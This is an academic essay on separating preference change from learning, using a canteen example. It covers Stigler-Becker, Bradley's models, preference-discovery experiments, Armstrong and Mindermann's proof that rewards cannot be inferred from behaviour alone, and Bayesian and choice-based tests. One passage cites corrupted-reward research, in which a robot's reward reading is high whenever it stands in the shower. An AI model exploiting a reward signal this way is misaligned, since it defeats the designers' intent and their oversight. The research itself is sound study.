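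An opinion piece in Mises Daily asks why heroin users don't take up music if everyone has the same tastes and music keeps getting more rewarding. The piece argues that Stigler and Becker have only moved the differences between people from tastes into other variables. Stigler and Becker partly concede this, saying they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

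Stigler and Becker make the same objection to explaining behavior by taste change, which they say provides "endless degrees of freedom". Explanations based on changes in prices and incomes must at least fit the laws of demand, such as the rule that people generally buy less of something when its price rises.

This is a good reply when an economist ties consumption capital to something measurable, such as the number of curries Ruth has eaten, because a specific theory can then make a false prediction. But its failure wouldn't refute the general rule, since the economist could try another kind of capital. The prediction about taxes has the same limitation, because Stigler and Becker use it to tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones and assume fixed tastes in both cases.

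### Bradley's three models

The philosopher Richard Bradley examines how much a theory with fixed tastes can cover. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models that differ in what they allow to change:

- Classical conditioning explains every change of preference by new information, and holds the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed.
- Jeffrey conditioning also lets her prior beliefs change, but still holds her fundamental desires fixed.
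- Generalised conditioning lets all three change.

The second model takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who extended Bayesian updating to uncertain evidence.

Suppose Ruth values a curry at 3 points more than the soup if it isn't greasy and 3 points less if it is. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it's greasy, so she expects the curry to be 1.8 points worse than the soup. If she tastes it and finds that it isn't greasy, the curry is 3 points ahead in the first model. If a smell from the kitchen lowers her probability of grease to 30% without making her certain of anything, the second model can represent the change, and the curry is 1.2 points ahead.

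In the third model, she could still think the curry is probably greasy but come to like greasy food, so either kind of curry is worth 3 points more than soup. This is the same lead the curry had after the tasting, so under softmax with β = 1, she chooses it about 95% of the time in both cases.

The first two models explain changes of mind by learning, and the third also allows drift. The argument for using the two narrower models is that we then have to say what the agent found out or came to believe. If Ruth already knew everything relevant about the curry and still changed her mind, these models can't explain the change unless we redescribe her options, for example by treating "curry when tired of lentils" as a different dish.

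Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A model of non-informational preference change* that a model in which preferences change only in response to new information is elegant but misses changes that come from experience or psychological shifts. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. Ruth might know how hot, filling and healthy every dish is, and switch to the curry because heat has started to matter to her. This explains her switch as drift and traces the drift to a particular feature of the dishes.

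Generalised conditioning best describes people whose desires change, but it is also the most open to the objection that it can accommodate anything, because it holds nothing fixed. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticises Bradley's approach to preference change on other grounds, saying that it is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change.

### Learners who stop too soon

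Stigler and Becker's music lover gets better at enjoying music, but she might instead be finding out how much she likes it. Economists call this finding out *preference discovery*, following a 1996 proposal by Charles Plott. *Demand*, a book chapter on the economics of the arts, cites theories of both kinds to explain why people's taste for music grows with exposure.

In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) model a rational consumer, Alice, whose true preferences never change but who has to try things to learn what they are. Trying something new means giving up something she already knows she likes, so even a rational Alice may never try some things.

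Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the curry is 2 points better than the soup, and otherwise expects it to be 2 points worse. Trying it would give her 1 point less than the soup on average. If it turns out better, she gains 2 points at every later lunch, so the average benefit is half a point for each lunch she has left. She should try it if she has more than two lunches left. If the canteen served curry only one day in ten, she would need more than 20 lunches left. If she has too few lunches left, she should eat soup until she leaves, even though she might prefer the curry.

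The theory predicts that Alice will reverse some of her choices while she is learning, and that these reversals will eventually stop. But her choices may settle before she has discovered all her preferences. Her remaining errors should mostly be about dishes she underrates, because she tends to leave those alone, whereas she tends to try the ones she overrates and discover her mistake.

Delaney and colleagues (2019) tested these ideas in an online experiment that 646 people completed. Participants spent a budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, and on ten fictional fruits, each with a fixed value between 50 and 80. They saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought a unit of it, and then the software showed them the true value. Some played 10 rounds and others 20, and only some of the fruits were available in each round.

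Participants reversed some of their choices, and after the fifth round the rate of reversals fell by about 0.6 percentage points a round. This trend didn't appear when the analysis included earlier rounds, probably because participants had few previous choices to contradict in those rounds. The values were fixed, so none of the reversals came from a change in the rewards. They didn't all come from learning either. In 21% of all choices, participants bought something they had already tried when they could have bought a good they knew was worth more points.

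By the end of 20 rounds, most participants had stopped exploring. About 75% had bought nothing new in the last five rounds, but only 58% had tried every fruit worth more than bread. On average, they underestimated the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points. An observer who waited for their choices to settle and then inferred their values from those choices would have been wrong about many participants.

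The experiment can't establish whether people's real tastes are fixed, because the researchers fixed the values themselves. It does show that settled choices are weak evidence that someone has finished learning. Participants lost few points to their mistakes, and those in the 20-round version were earning 95.4% of the possible points by the last round. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses from choices such as buying a house or taking a job, which people make rarely and can't easily try out first.

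## Why behaviour cannot separate reward from rationality, and what time adds

Delaney and colleagues could tell which of their participants' choices were mistakes because they had set the value of every fruit. Nobody has set the value of Ruth's lunches, so an observer has to work out from her behaviour both what she wants and how good she is at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible from behaviour alone, even for an observer who knows what Ruth would do in every situation. Their argument is about a single policy, but it extends to choices that change over time, where it applies unequally to learning and drift.

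### Any reward fits any policy

In their model, a planner p and a reward R together produce the policy π = p(R). The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so she would learn nothing more by watching Ruth for longer. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* if it produces π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. If Ruth has curry every day, she may love curry and choose well, or she may love soup and have a planner that picks curry whatever she wants.

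Probabilities don't help by themselves. To weigh up the possible rewards, a Bayesian observer needs

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and P(p), the probability of each planner, has to come from somewhere other than Ruth's behaviour. Suppose the observer allows only two planners, a good chooser who takes the dish she prefers and a contrary one who takes the other. Before seeing any lunches, she thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer either dish. If she also thinks 99% of people are good choosers, a daily curry makes it 99 to 1 that Ruth prefers curry. If she thinks half of them are, the odds stay even, and another 50 curries won't move them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

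This is much worse than the ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the agent plans by softmax. In that case, the reward is determined except for the choice of the function v in Cao and colleagues' formula (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

### The cost of a wrong guess

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. Suppose it orders curry or soup for each of Ruth's next 50 lunches, and she gets 1 point for the dish she prefers and 0 for the other. Ordering k curries loses her 50 − k points if she prefers curry and k points if she prefers soup. Whatever k is, the larger of these losses is at least 25, half the maximum possible loss. If the assistant infers that she prefers curry and orders it every day, she could lose all 50 points.

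Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study an agent that sees a possibly false reading of its reward, such as a household robot whose reading is high whenever it stands in the shower. They pair each reward function, scaled from 0 to 1, with its reverse, 1 − R. With a suitable false reading, both give the robot exactly the same observations, so it behaves the same way under both, and its two totals always add up to the number of steps. The robot can do well on one only by doing badly on the other. Armstrong and Mindermann treat Ruth's policy as a corrupted version of the best policy for her reward, and carry the bound over:

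$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Here Reg(π, R) is the regret of the assistant's policy π if the true reward is R. Whatever the assistant does, some reward makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, objected that this result was not new because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it.

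The bound describes the worst case, and it depends on how many rewards are still possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for regret measured as a share of the available value, and requires only that the candidate rewards be varied enough. In its two-state example, the best policy is to alternate between the states, which loses half the value under either reward. If Ruth's assistant could rule out a preference for soup, it could order curry every day and lose nothing.

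### Three degenerate pairs

Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because they had assumed nothing about how the reading relates to the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring simple explanations, which is how researchers usually avoid such results, doesn't solve the observer's problem here. This holds even though an explanation in which Ruth loves soup but always eats curry sounds needlessly complicated.

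The first three planner-reward pairs fit any policy π. The *indifferent* pair has a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero for everything. On this account, Ruth wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The *greedy* pair, used in the earlier drift construction, gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does, so Ruth wants to do exactly what she does. The *anti-greedy* pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, so Ruth hates exactly what she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

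None of these pairs is a plausible account of a person, because none allows for ordinary mistakes. Ruth has no regret under the indifferent and greedy pairs and loses a point at every step under the anti-greedy one.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length K of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Take a program for any compatible pair (p, R). A short extra instruction applies p to R and gives the policy π. From π, another short instruction builds any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, for example, it is "reward 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0", plus a search for the largest reward. The whole detour costs at most some constant number of bits c:

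$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the minimum.

The same method works on a reasonable pair. Suppose (p, R) describes Ruth well: she likes curry and usually manages to get it, apart from a few familiar human errors. Define the planner −p as the one that treats any reward the way p treats its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives back p(R), which is π. In this version, Ruth dislikes curry, reliably seeks out what she dislikes, and gets food she likes only by mistake. The new pair adds only two minus signs, so its complexity is within c of the original's.

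How much this proves depends on the size of c. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for c and require only a language in which c is "intuitively low enough". The NIPS reviewer asked for an upper bound on the constant, but was reading an earlier draft with a different version of the theorem.

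Whether a strict simplicity prior penalises the reversed pair for its two minus signs depends on the language the programs are written in. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost rather than maximising a reward, and in a language built on that convention, the natural planner is one that picks the lowest number. The program is the same length whether we interpret that number as a cost Ruth avoids or a reward she perversely throws away.

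### What remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that bad explanations are about as simple as the simplest one, but not that the good explanation is more complex. If the account of Ruth that we would all accept were the simplest, a precise enough preference for simplicity might still select it. Armstrong and Mindermann think that account isn't the simplest, but they label this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

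One argument is that human irrationality is complicated to describe. In a study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A good account of a person must include how large such effects are, and why this one seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgments about rationality vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and after hearing arguments, people changed their minds about what was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. A third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

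The first argument is weak because Ruth's policy is complex too, so the comparison depends on whether the good explanation needs much more information than the policy does. If Ruth's brain contains something like a want and a process of learning, the shortest program for her behaviour might describe both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they must contain that program and add a wrapper.

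A good explanation has to account for more than behaviour. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a bidder at an auction who prefers either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". The word "sweet" may or may not sway her towards the milk chocolate. That makes four kinds of bidder but only two patterns of bids, since someone who prefers dark chocolate but is swayed by the label would also bid high for milk. An explanation that tells us which kind of bidder she is therefore contains information that her bids don't.

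The shortest program for such an explanation must produce both the policy and the list of biases, so it will be much longer than the program for the policy alone unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the policy. Nobody has found one, which is evidence, but not proof, that none exists. The NIPS reviewer first called this assumption strong and unjustified, then accepted the explanation in the authors' reply and raised the paper's score.

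### Adding time

The results above also apply to a policy under which Ruth switches from soup to curry, because Armstrong and Mindermann let the state contain the whole history.

In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses a third button, X. It then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. Perhaps it always wanted to press button 0, and X is coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press button 1, and X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or perhaps it is always rational, and X switches which button gives it pleasure, which is the drift explanation. We could add a learning explanation, in which the agent always wants to press whichever button works and learns from X that the working button has changed. The agent's complete algorithm is only a few lines long and is consistent with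 all four explanations.

Suppose soup is worth 5 points to Ruth and curry 7, but she initially guesses that curry is worth 2. She counts the guess as one tasting and averages it with the value of each curry she eats. She tries curry on Fridays and eats soup on other days, until her estimate for curry passes 5 and she switches to curry every day. Her estimate is (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 after one curry and (2 + 7 + 7)/3 ≈ 5.3 after two, so she eats curry on the first two Fridays and every day from the third Monday. If those two curries had been badly cooked and worth only 3 each, her estimate would have been about 2.7 and she would have kept eating soup.

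In the learning explanation, the reward stays fixed at (5, 7), and the first guess, the averaging and the Fridays are all part of the planner. The greedy pair puts all three in the reward instead, so the reward depends on the history and is 1 for whichever dish the learner would choose next.

Ruth now wants curry on the first Friday, soup on the following Monday and curry every day from week three, and she always chooses what she wants. This is a drift explanation because, by the rule adopted earlier, a reward that depends on the full history counts as a changing one. The reversed pair also has a version that involves change over time, in which Ruth likes curry less than soup but chooses it more reliably the more curries she eats.

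The earlier drift construction matched one record of choices, but this one matches what Ruth would have done after any history, including those in which the cook was bad or someone gave her a free tasting on the first morning. If the learner would switch to curry after the tasting, the greedy reward is highest for curry at that point, because it is constructed to favour whatever the learner would choose. A defender of drift can therefore say that the tasting changed Ruth's taste, and can give the same reply to any other experiment on her choices.

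### Learning converts to drift, but not back

Armstrong and Mindermann's operations show an asymmetry between learning and drift, though they don't compare the two in this way. Any program for a learning explanation can be turned into a program for a drift explanation by adding at most c bits. To do this, we keep the learner's program, run it on the history, and give a reward of 1 to the dish it picks.

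The resulting drift explanation still contains Ruth's first guess of 2 and her habit of averaging, so one could fairly call it a restated learning explanation. But Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the program, and restating learning as drift adds little code.

Conversely, we can easily turn a drift explanation into a learning explanation by using the earlier construction, which gives Ruth a new belief for every choice. But those beliefs needn't respond to anything she tastes, and few people would call that learning.

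Not every drifting agent can be converted into a sensible learner, meaning one who has a fixed, strict preference between the two dishes and whose average regret falls towards zero. Suppose Ruth's reward drifts so that she wants soup for a month, then curry for a month, and so on forever, whatever either dish tastes like. The program for this is very short. But a learner who behaved the same way would be wrong half the time, whichever dish she really preferred. Her average regret would settle at half the difference in reward between the dishes, so no sensible learner matches this behaviour.

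Even where a sensible learner exists, a program would have to find it. The program could search through all the pairs until it reached one that reproduced the policy and passed a test for sensible learning. It would be short only if the test were short, and writing the test requires a definition of sensible learning, which is the missing assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair would probably already solve the problem.

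It follows that the simplest learning explanation can beat the simplest drift explanation by at most c bits, while drift can win by any margin. Fifty years of receipts would not raise that limit. With a small c, simplicity alone gives learning almost no protection. (Simplicity can do more within a restricted family of models, such as rewards that may move only a little each day.)

### Better measures of simplicity

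An obvious objection concerns the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the good explanation of Ruth and every rival explanation takes a million characters. Changing languages alters all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, and note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

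A less contrived proposal is to use a language with built-in terms for wanting, expecting and being mistaken, in which the description of Ruth as a learner might be very short. People may well think in such a language, which would explain why it seems obvious to them that she has learned something. But whoever designs the language has to decide what counts as wanting and what counts as a mistake, and they can't work that out from Ruth's behaviour.

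Another proposal is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, since a brain has to choose lunch in a reasonable time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower if it runs the policy once for every dish on the menu to find the one that matches. It can be about as fast as the policy if its planner can read the reward's source code, extract the policy and run it once.

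Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has either an almost empty planner or an almost empty reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex doesn't help either. Ruth could want nothing for the first five weeks and want exactly what she does for the other five. This spreads the complexity between planner and reward but is no more believable.

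Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the proof, notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every way that machine-learning researchers penalise complicated models. He thinks it suggests that the other penalties would fail too.

A prior based on how minds came about might do better than one based on length. Some researchers explain biases as the best use of limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved, and we could use this explanation to judge which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false, and contraception is a counterexample.

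Perhaps the most troubling objection is that the same argument would count against preferring simple laws in physics. A description of the universe with no starting conditions and a "law" that everything happens exactly as it did would be almost as short as the shortest physics, yet physicists prefer simple laws and seem to do well by it. But physicists can test the same laws on new starting conditions, whereas nobody can put a different reward into Ruth's planner and watch what it does. The rival explanations of Ruth predict the same behaviour in every situation and differ only on what would be good for her.

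### Looking inside the agent

An observer who could examine Ruth's brain might do better. Armstrong's informal version uses a person's brain wiring only to work out the policy, but an appendix to the paper allows it a larger role.

In the appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with a particular pair of tens, which is unlikely on the cards alone, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* adds that questioning Alice wouldn't settle which one she has.

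We might be able to tell the two versions of Alice apart by their algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who read the code would know which Alice they were dealing with, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

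If Ruth was learning, her brain represented the curry as greasy in week one, whereas if her taste drifted, it did not. A neuroscientist could look for that representation, but brain activity isn't labelled, so they would first have to decide which patterns count as expecting and which as wanting. Ruth's own account, "I thought it would be greasy", also needs interpreting because it is more behaviour. It separates the explanations only if we assume that she knows why she chose the soup and is telling the truth, which is reasonable in her case.

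### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. People who watch the same friend often agree about what she wants and where she went wrong. Because the theorem applies to people as well as machines, this agreement means they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a minimal set of normative assumptions that, with enough data, could settle the rest.

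Some philosophers would say this makes "what Ruth wants" partly a matter of how we choose to describe her. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares the split into preference and rationality to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as an agent because that helps us predict it. But we make the split to find out what people want so that someone can help them get it, and we could predict Ruth's lunches perfectly without making it.

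Armstrong later tried to spell out a fuller set of assumptions. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, his procedure starts from "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons a person makes within their own picture of a situation, and combines them step by step into a single utility function. If Ruth said in week one that she'd have the curry if it weren't so greasy, that would express a partial preference for less greasy curry and favour the learning explanation.

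Other researchers assume a value for one unknown so that they can infer another. In an example from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers assume that a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some reasonable restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, they can then infer those beliefs from the player's choice of serves. Similarly, if the canteen manager knew how much Ruth liked each dish, she could work out from the receipts what Ruth had expected of the curry.

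*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the same impossibility result and proposes using cases where the reward is already known to learn how people behave. The fruit-buying experiment could supply such cases. The manager could fit a model of learning to its participants and apply it to Ruth, but she would be assuming that Ruth learns about curry the way they learned about imaginary fruit, and that Ruth's tastes did not change while she was learning.

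## What Bayesian updating rules out

If Ruth the learner can believe anything on any day, her beliefs can explain any record of choices. We can restrict her beliefs by requiring her to update them by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each possibility (her *prior*), receives some evidence (a *signal*), and uses the rule to work out a new probability (her *posterior*). To do this, she also needs to know how likely each signal was under each possibility. An observer who doesn't know which likelihoods she used can choose ones that explain almost any change of belief.

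### A signal that never came

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks what an analyst could rule out if he could see people's beliefs directly. Many people share a prior about some fixed fact, and each receives an independent signal. The analyst sees the exact distribution of their posteriors and knows the true frequency of each signal. The canteen manager has no such information, but Molavi deliberately chose assumptions that make it easy to detect people who aren't Bayesian.

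Suppose 100 new employees all think there is a 0.5 chance that the curry is better than the soup. Each tries a small sample of the curry, and afterwards they all put the chance at 0.9. This looks suspicious, because everyone moved the same way. But suppose they had expected, with probability 4/9, a signal that would have taken them to 0, and it never came. Then their expected posterior was

$$\tfrac{5}{9}(0.9) + \tfrac{4}{9}(0) = 0.5$$

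which equals their prior, as Bayes' rule requires. For example, they might have believed that a sample always tastes good if the curry is the better dish, and tastes good one time in nine if it isn't. A good sample then takes them to 0.9 and a bad one to 0. All 100 samples tasted good.

Molavi proves that this trick almost always works. Write $\mu_0(A)$ for the prior probability of any claim $A$, and $\bar\mu_1(A)$ for the average posterior across the group. The beliefs fit Bayes' rule under some set of expectations if and only if there is a constant $c$ such that

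$$\bar\mu_1(A) \le c\,\mu_0(A) \quad \text{for every } A.$$

When $c$ is above 1, Molavi constructs the expectations by assigning a total probability of $1/c$ to the signals that arrived and the rest to a signal that nobody received. The posterior after the missing signal must be $(c\mu_0 - \bar\mu_1)/(c-1)$ for the average posterior to equal the prior, and the inequality ensures that this is not negative. For the employees, the smallest $c$ that works is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives the 5/9 and 4/9 above. With a larger $c$, the missing signal would have lowered their beliefs less. With $c = 9$, they expected, with probability 8/9, a signal that would have lowered their beliefs only to 0.45.

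With finitely many possibilities, a suitable $c$ exists unless the prior gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the average posterior. For example, someone who was certain that the curry was worse could never learn otherwise. If the prior gives every one of these possibilities some chance, any pattern of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule. The condition is slightly stricter with infinitely many possibilities. If the prior for the reward gap is a bell curve and the average posterior is a bell curve twice as wide, the ratio of the average posterior to the prior grows without limit in the tails, so no $c$ works.

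### Expecting the right signals

We could instead require people to be right about how often each signal occurs. A Bayesian's prior is the average of the posteriors she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If those weights are the true frequencies, the average posterior in a large group must equal the prior. Her belief is then a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value, given what she knows now, is its present value. Molavi shows that this equality is the only restriction that correct expectations add. It rules out learning for the employees, because if 5/9 of them end at 0.9, the others have to end at 0.

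Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, propose a condition between these two. As Molavi describes it, people may misjudge how often a signal occurs, but they can't expect one that never does. With only two possibilities, some people's beliefs must rise and others' must fall, unless nobody's belief changes. The table applies all three conditions to groups who start at 0.5.

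| Where the group ends | Average | Any expectations | Only signals that occur | Correct frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| 25% at 0.8 and 75% at 1 | 0.95 | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| 90% at 0.9 and 10% at 0.3 | 0.84 | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 50% at 0.9 and 50% at 0.1 | 0.50 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The row ending at 0.8 and 1 is Molavi's example. In the row below it, people could have expected to reach 0.9 with probability 1/3 and 0.3 with probability 2/3, which averages to 0.5. They would then have been Bayesian but badly wrong about how often they would hear good news.

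Shmaya and Yariv show that if participants may hold any expectations about how an experiment works, all behaviour fits standard updating, even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. They suggest generating the information during the experiment, which limits what participants can plausibly expect. For example, the manager could mix good and bad samples on a tray in front of the employees and let each draw one without looking.

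She could also ask people in advance what they expect to believe later. Molavi notes that Bohren and Hauser (2023) study this kind of data. A Bayesian whose belief starts at 0.5 can give at most a 5/9 chance to ending at 0.9, so an employee who starts at 0.5 and answers "almost certainly" isn't updating by Bayes' rule.

### One shared fact or many separate tastes

In Molavi's model, everyone is learning about the same fact, and expectations are "correct" only if they match the signal frequencies in the world as it actually is. Knowing how often good and bad curry produce good samples is not enough. Suppose the employees are right that good curry always produces a good sample and bad curry produces one a ninth of the time. If the curry really is better, all 100 employees will still move from 0.5 to 0.9, because the bad samples they thought possible never arrive.

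These employees fail the martingale test even though they made no mistake. They all answered the same question, so their 100 answers count as only one case. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain hasn't made an error if it rains on the whole town.

The test is fairer when each person has a separate question, such as whether she herself likes cardamom. Suppose half of people do. If the employees are *well calibrated*, meaning that about half of the things they give a 50% chance turn out to be true, some estimates will rise and others will fall, and the average will stay near 0.5. If all 100 estimates rise to 0.9, the employees' expectations were badly wrong or something other than evidence changed their estimates.

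Predictable change in one direction is therefore evidence that an agent is not a well-calibrated learner. If Ruth can foresee that next month's evidence will make her think better of the curry, she already has a reason to think better of it today. The same is true of her estimate of how much better it is. In the earlier table, the gap Ruth acted on rose by 1.1 points each fortnight, from −2.2 to 2.2. If she had been learning and had foreseen this rise, her estimate of the gap would have gone straight to 2.2.

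Unlike Bayesian updating, drift can change an agent's preferences in a way the agent already knows is coming. Ruth can know in January that she will be tired of lentils by March, and still want them in January.

A group that fails the test isn't necessarily drifting. Its members may have had wrong expectations, or they may be learning by a rule other than Bayes'. Suleymanov (2025) says in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* that a large body of evidence shows people often learn by other rules.

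### Testing with choices instead of beliefs

Frick and colleagues work out what an observer, such as the canteen manager, could learn from a large population's orders over several periods. She would know what share of people chose each option and how people's later choices varied with their earlier ones.

In their general model, each person's utility can change over time in any random way. The learning version requires the utility a person acts on to be her current expectation of a fixed but unknown taste $\tilde u$:

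$$u_t = E[\tilde u \mid \text{what she knows at time } t]$$

Another version, *taste persistence*, lets the taste itself change, but a taste near a given point is more likely to stay near it than a taste elsewhere is to move there.

Even the general model rules out some patterns of choice. Frick and colleagues give the example of two shops that normally stock one ordinary and one organic brand of milk. One week, the second shop also stocks another organic brand. That week, 80% of customers in each shop buy the ordinary brand, so the extra brand attracted none of its buyers, and the two groups of ordinary-milk buyers have the same mix of tastes. The following week, when both shops are back to two brands, these two groups must divide between the brands in the same proportions.

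If they don't, seeing the extra brand must have affected people who didn't buy it. The drift explanation in the previous section is compatible with that effect, because Ruth's reward could depend on everything that had happened to her. Frick and colleagues' general model rules it out, because tastes in that model change independently of what was on the menu.

### Consumption inertia

Learners' choices have a property that Frick and colleagues call *consumption inertia*. Suppose some learners choose soup from a menu that also includes curry, and later choose between just those two. At least some of them must choose soup again. They first chose it because they expected to like it better, and if new evidence were certain to turn them all towards curry, they should have expected to like curry better from the start.

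Here are the second-month choices of people who chose soup over curry in the first month at two imaginary canteens:

| Canteen | Soup again | Curry |
|---|---|---|
| Hill Street | 10% | 90% |
| Dock Road | 0% | 100% |

Only the Dock Road figures conflict with learning. The Hill Street figures are consistent with it, even though 90% of the soup eaters there switched, because well-calibrated learners can switch at that rate. Suppose the soup settles the stomachs of one person in ten, who like it 11 points more than the curry, while everyone else likes the curry 1 point more. Nobody knows at first which group they are in, so each person expects the soup to be better by 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.2 points and chooses it. Once they all find out, 90% switch to curry, though their average estimate still favours the soup by 0.2 points.

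A learner's choices can have a predictable trend even though her estimates can't, because a choice shows only which dish she thinks is better, not by how much.

The manager can learn more from the test by varying prices. If some people chose soup in the first month even when the curry was £2 cheaper, at least some of them must choose soup again at those prices in the second month. Dozens of such menus would test learning much more severely than one. If she also assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone in both months, she can measure each person's gap in points from the discount at which they switch, and check whether the average gap has changed.

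Frick and colleagues prove that inertia across all menus captures everything that learning adds to a general model with foresight, when today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's menu. (They also need one option that everybody always prefers to another, such as more money over less.)

### Consumption persistence

*Consumption persistence* compares people with different pasts. If this month's menu contains nothing new, people who chose curry last month must be at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose something else. Frick and colleagues show that this pattern is equivalent to taste persistence. Adding the curry eaters and a third canteen to the example gives:

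| Canteen | Curry in month two, after soup | Curry in month two, after curry | Inertia | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Street | 90% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Dock Road | 100% | 100% | No | Yes |
| Mill Lane | 20% | 70% | Yes | Yes |

Of the two explanations, the Hill Street figures on this menu fit only learning, the Dock Road figures fit only persistent tastes, and the Mill Lane figures fit both. The Mill Lane figures look the most like ordinary loyalty to a favourite dish, so a manager who saw that most people kept ordering the same thing would have no reason to favour either explanation.

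Persistence is also quite demanding. Suppose tastes move between a few types according to fixed probabilities, and the overall mix is stable. Subject to a technical condition, Frick and colleagues show that choices are persistent only if each person keeps her taste with some fixed probability and otherwise draws a new one from the overall mix. If 80% of people prefer soup and the probability of keeping a taste is one half, then 90% of soup eaters and 60% of curry eaters will repeat their choice. The overall split stays at 80/20, so this kind of drift couldn't explain a whole canteen moving from soup to curry.

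### Consumption stationarity

In the last test, *consumption stationarity*, each person commits in month one to a dish for that month and a dish for the next. A learner should never choose soup followed by curry if she could have had the same dish both times. If she expects to like the soup better this month, her best guess now is that she will like it better next month too.

| Plan chosen in month one | People learning about a fixed taste | People who expect to tire of soup |
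|---|---|---|
| Soup, then soup | 70% | 10% |
| Curry, then curry | 30% | 20% |
| Soup, then curry | 0% | 70% |
| Curry, then soup | 0% | 0% |

Except when options tie, even a small share of people choosing a mixed plan would conflict with the learning model. But that model treats total utility as the sum of separate monthly utilities, so it cannot represent a fixed preference for variety, which could also lead someone to choose a mixed plan.

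A population that chooses only unmixed plans isn't necessarily learning. People whose tastes will change without warning would also plan to have their present favourite twice. So would people who know that their tastes drift but can't predict the direction, because their expected taste next month is the same as their taste today.

This wandering taste can also be a martingale, which is a serious problem for all of these tests. We can call a person's taste in the final month her "true" taste, and treat her taste in each earlier month as an estimate of it. Her choices then fit the learning equation exactly, even though her taste changed every month. The tests can therefore refute learning with correct expectations, but not drift in general. They separate the two explanations only when the drift has a direction that people can foresee.

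### What the tests need

The tests need many comparable people whose tastes and information vary independently. Frick and colleagues treat the observed shares as exact, as they would be in an unlimited population. In a real canteen, a manager can't easily establish that a share is zero. If 1% of soup eaters would choose soup again and she watches 90 of them, there is about a 40% chance that she will see none choose it again.

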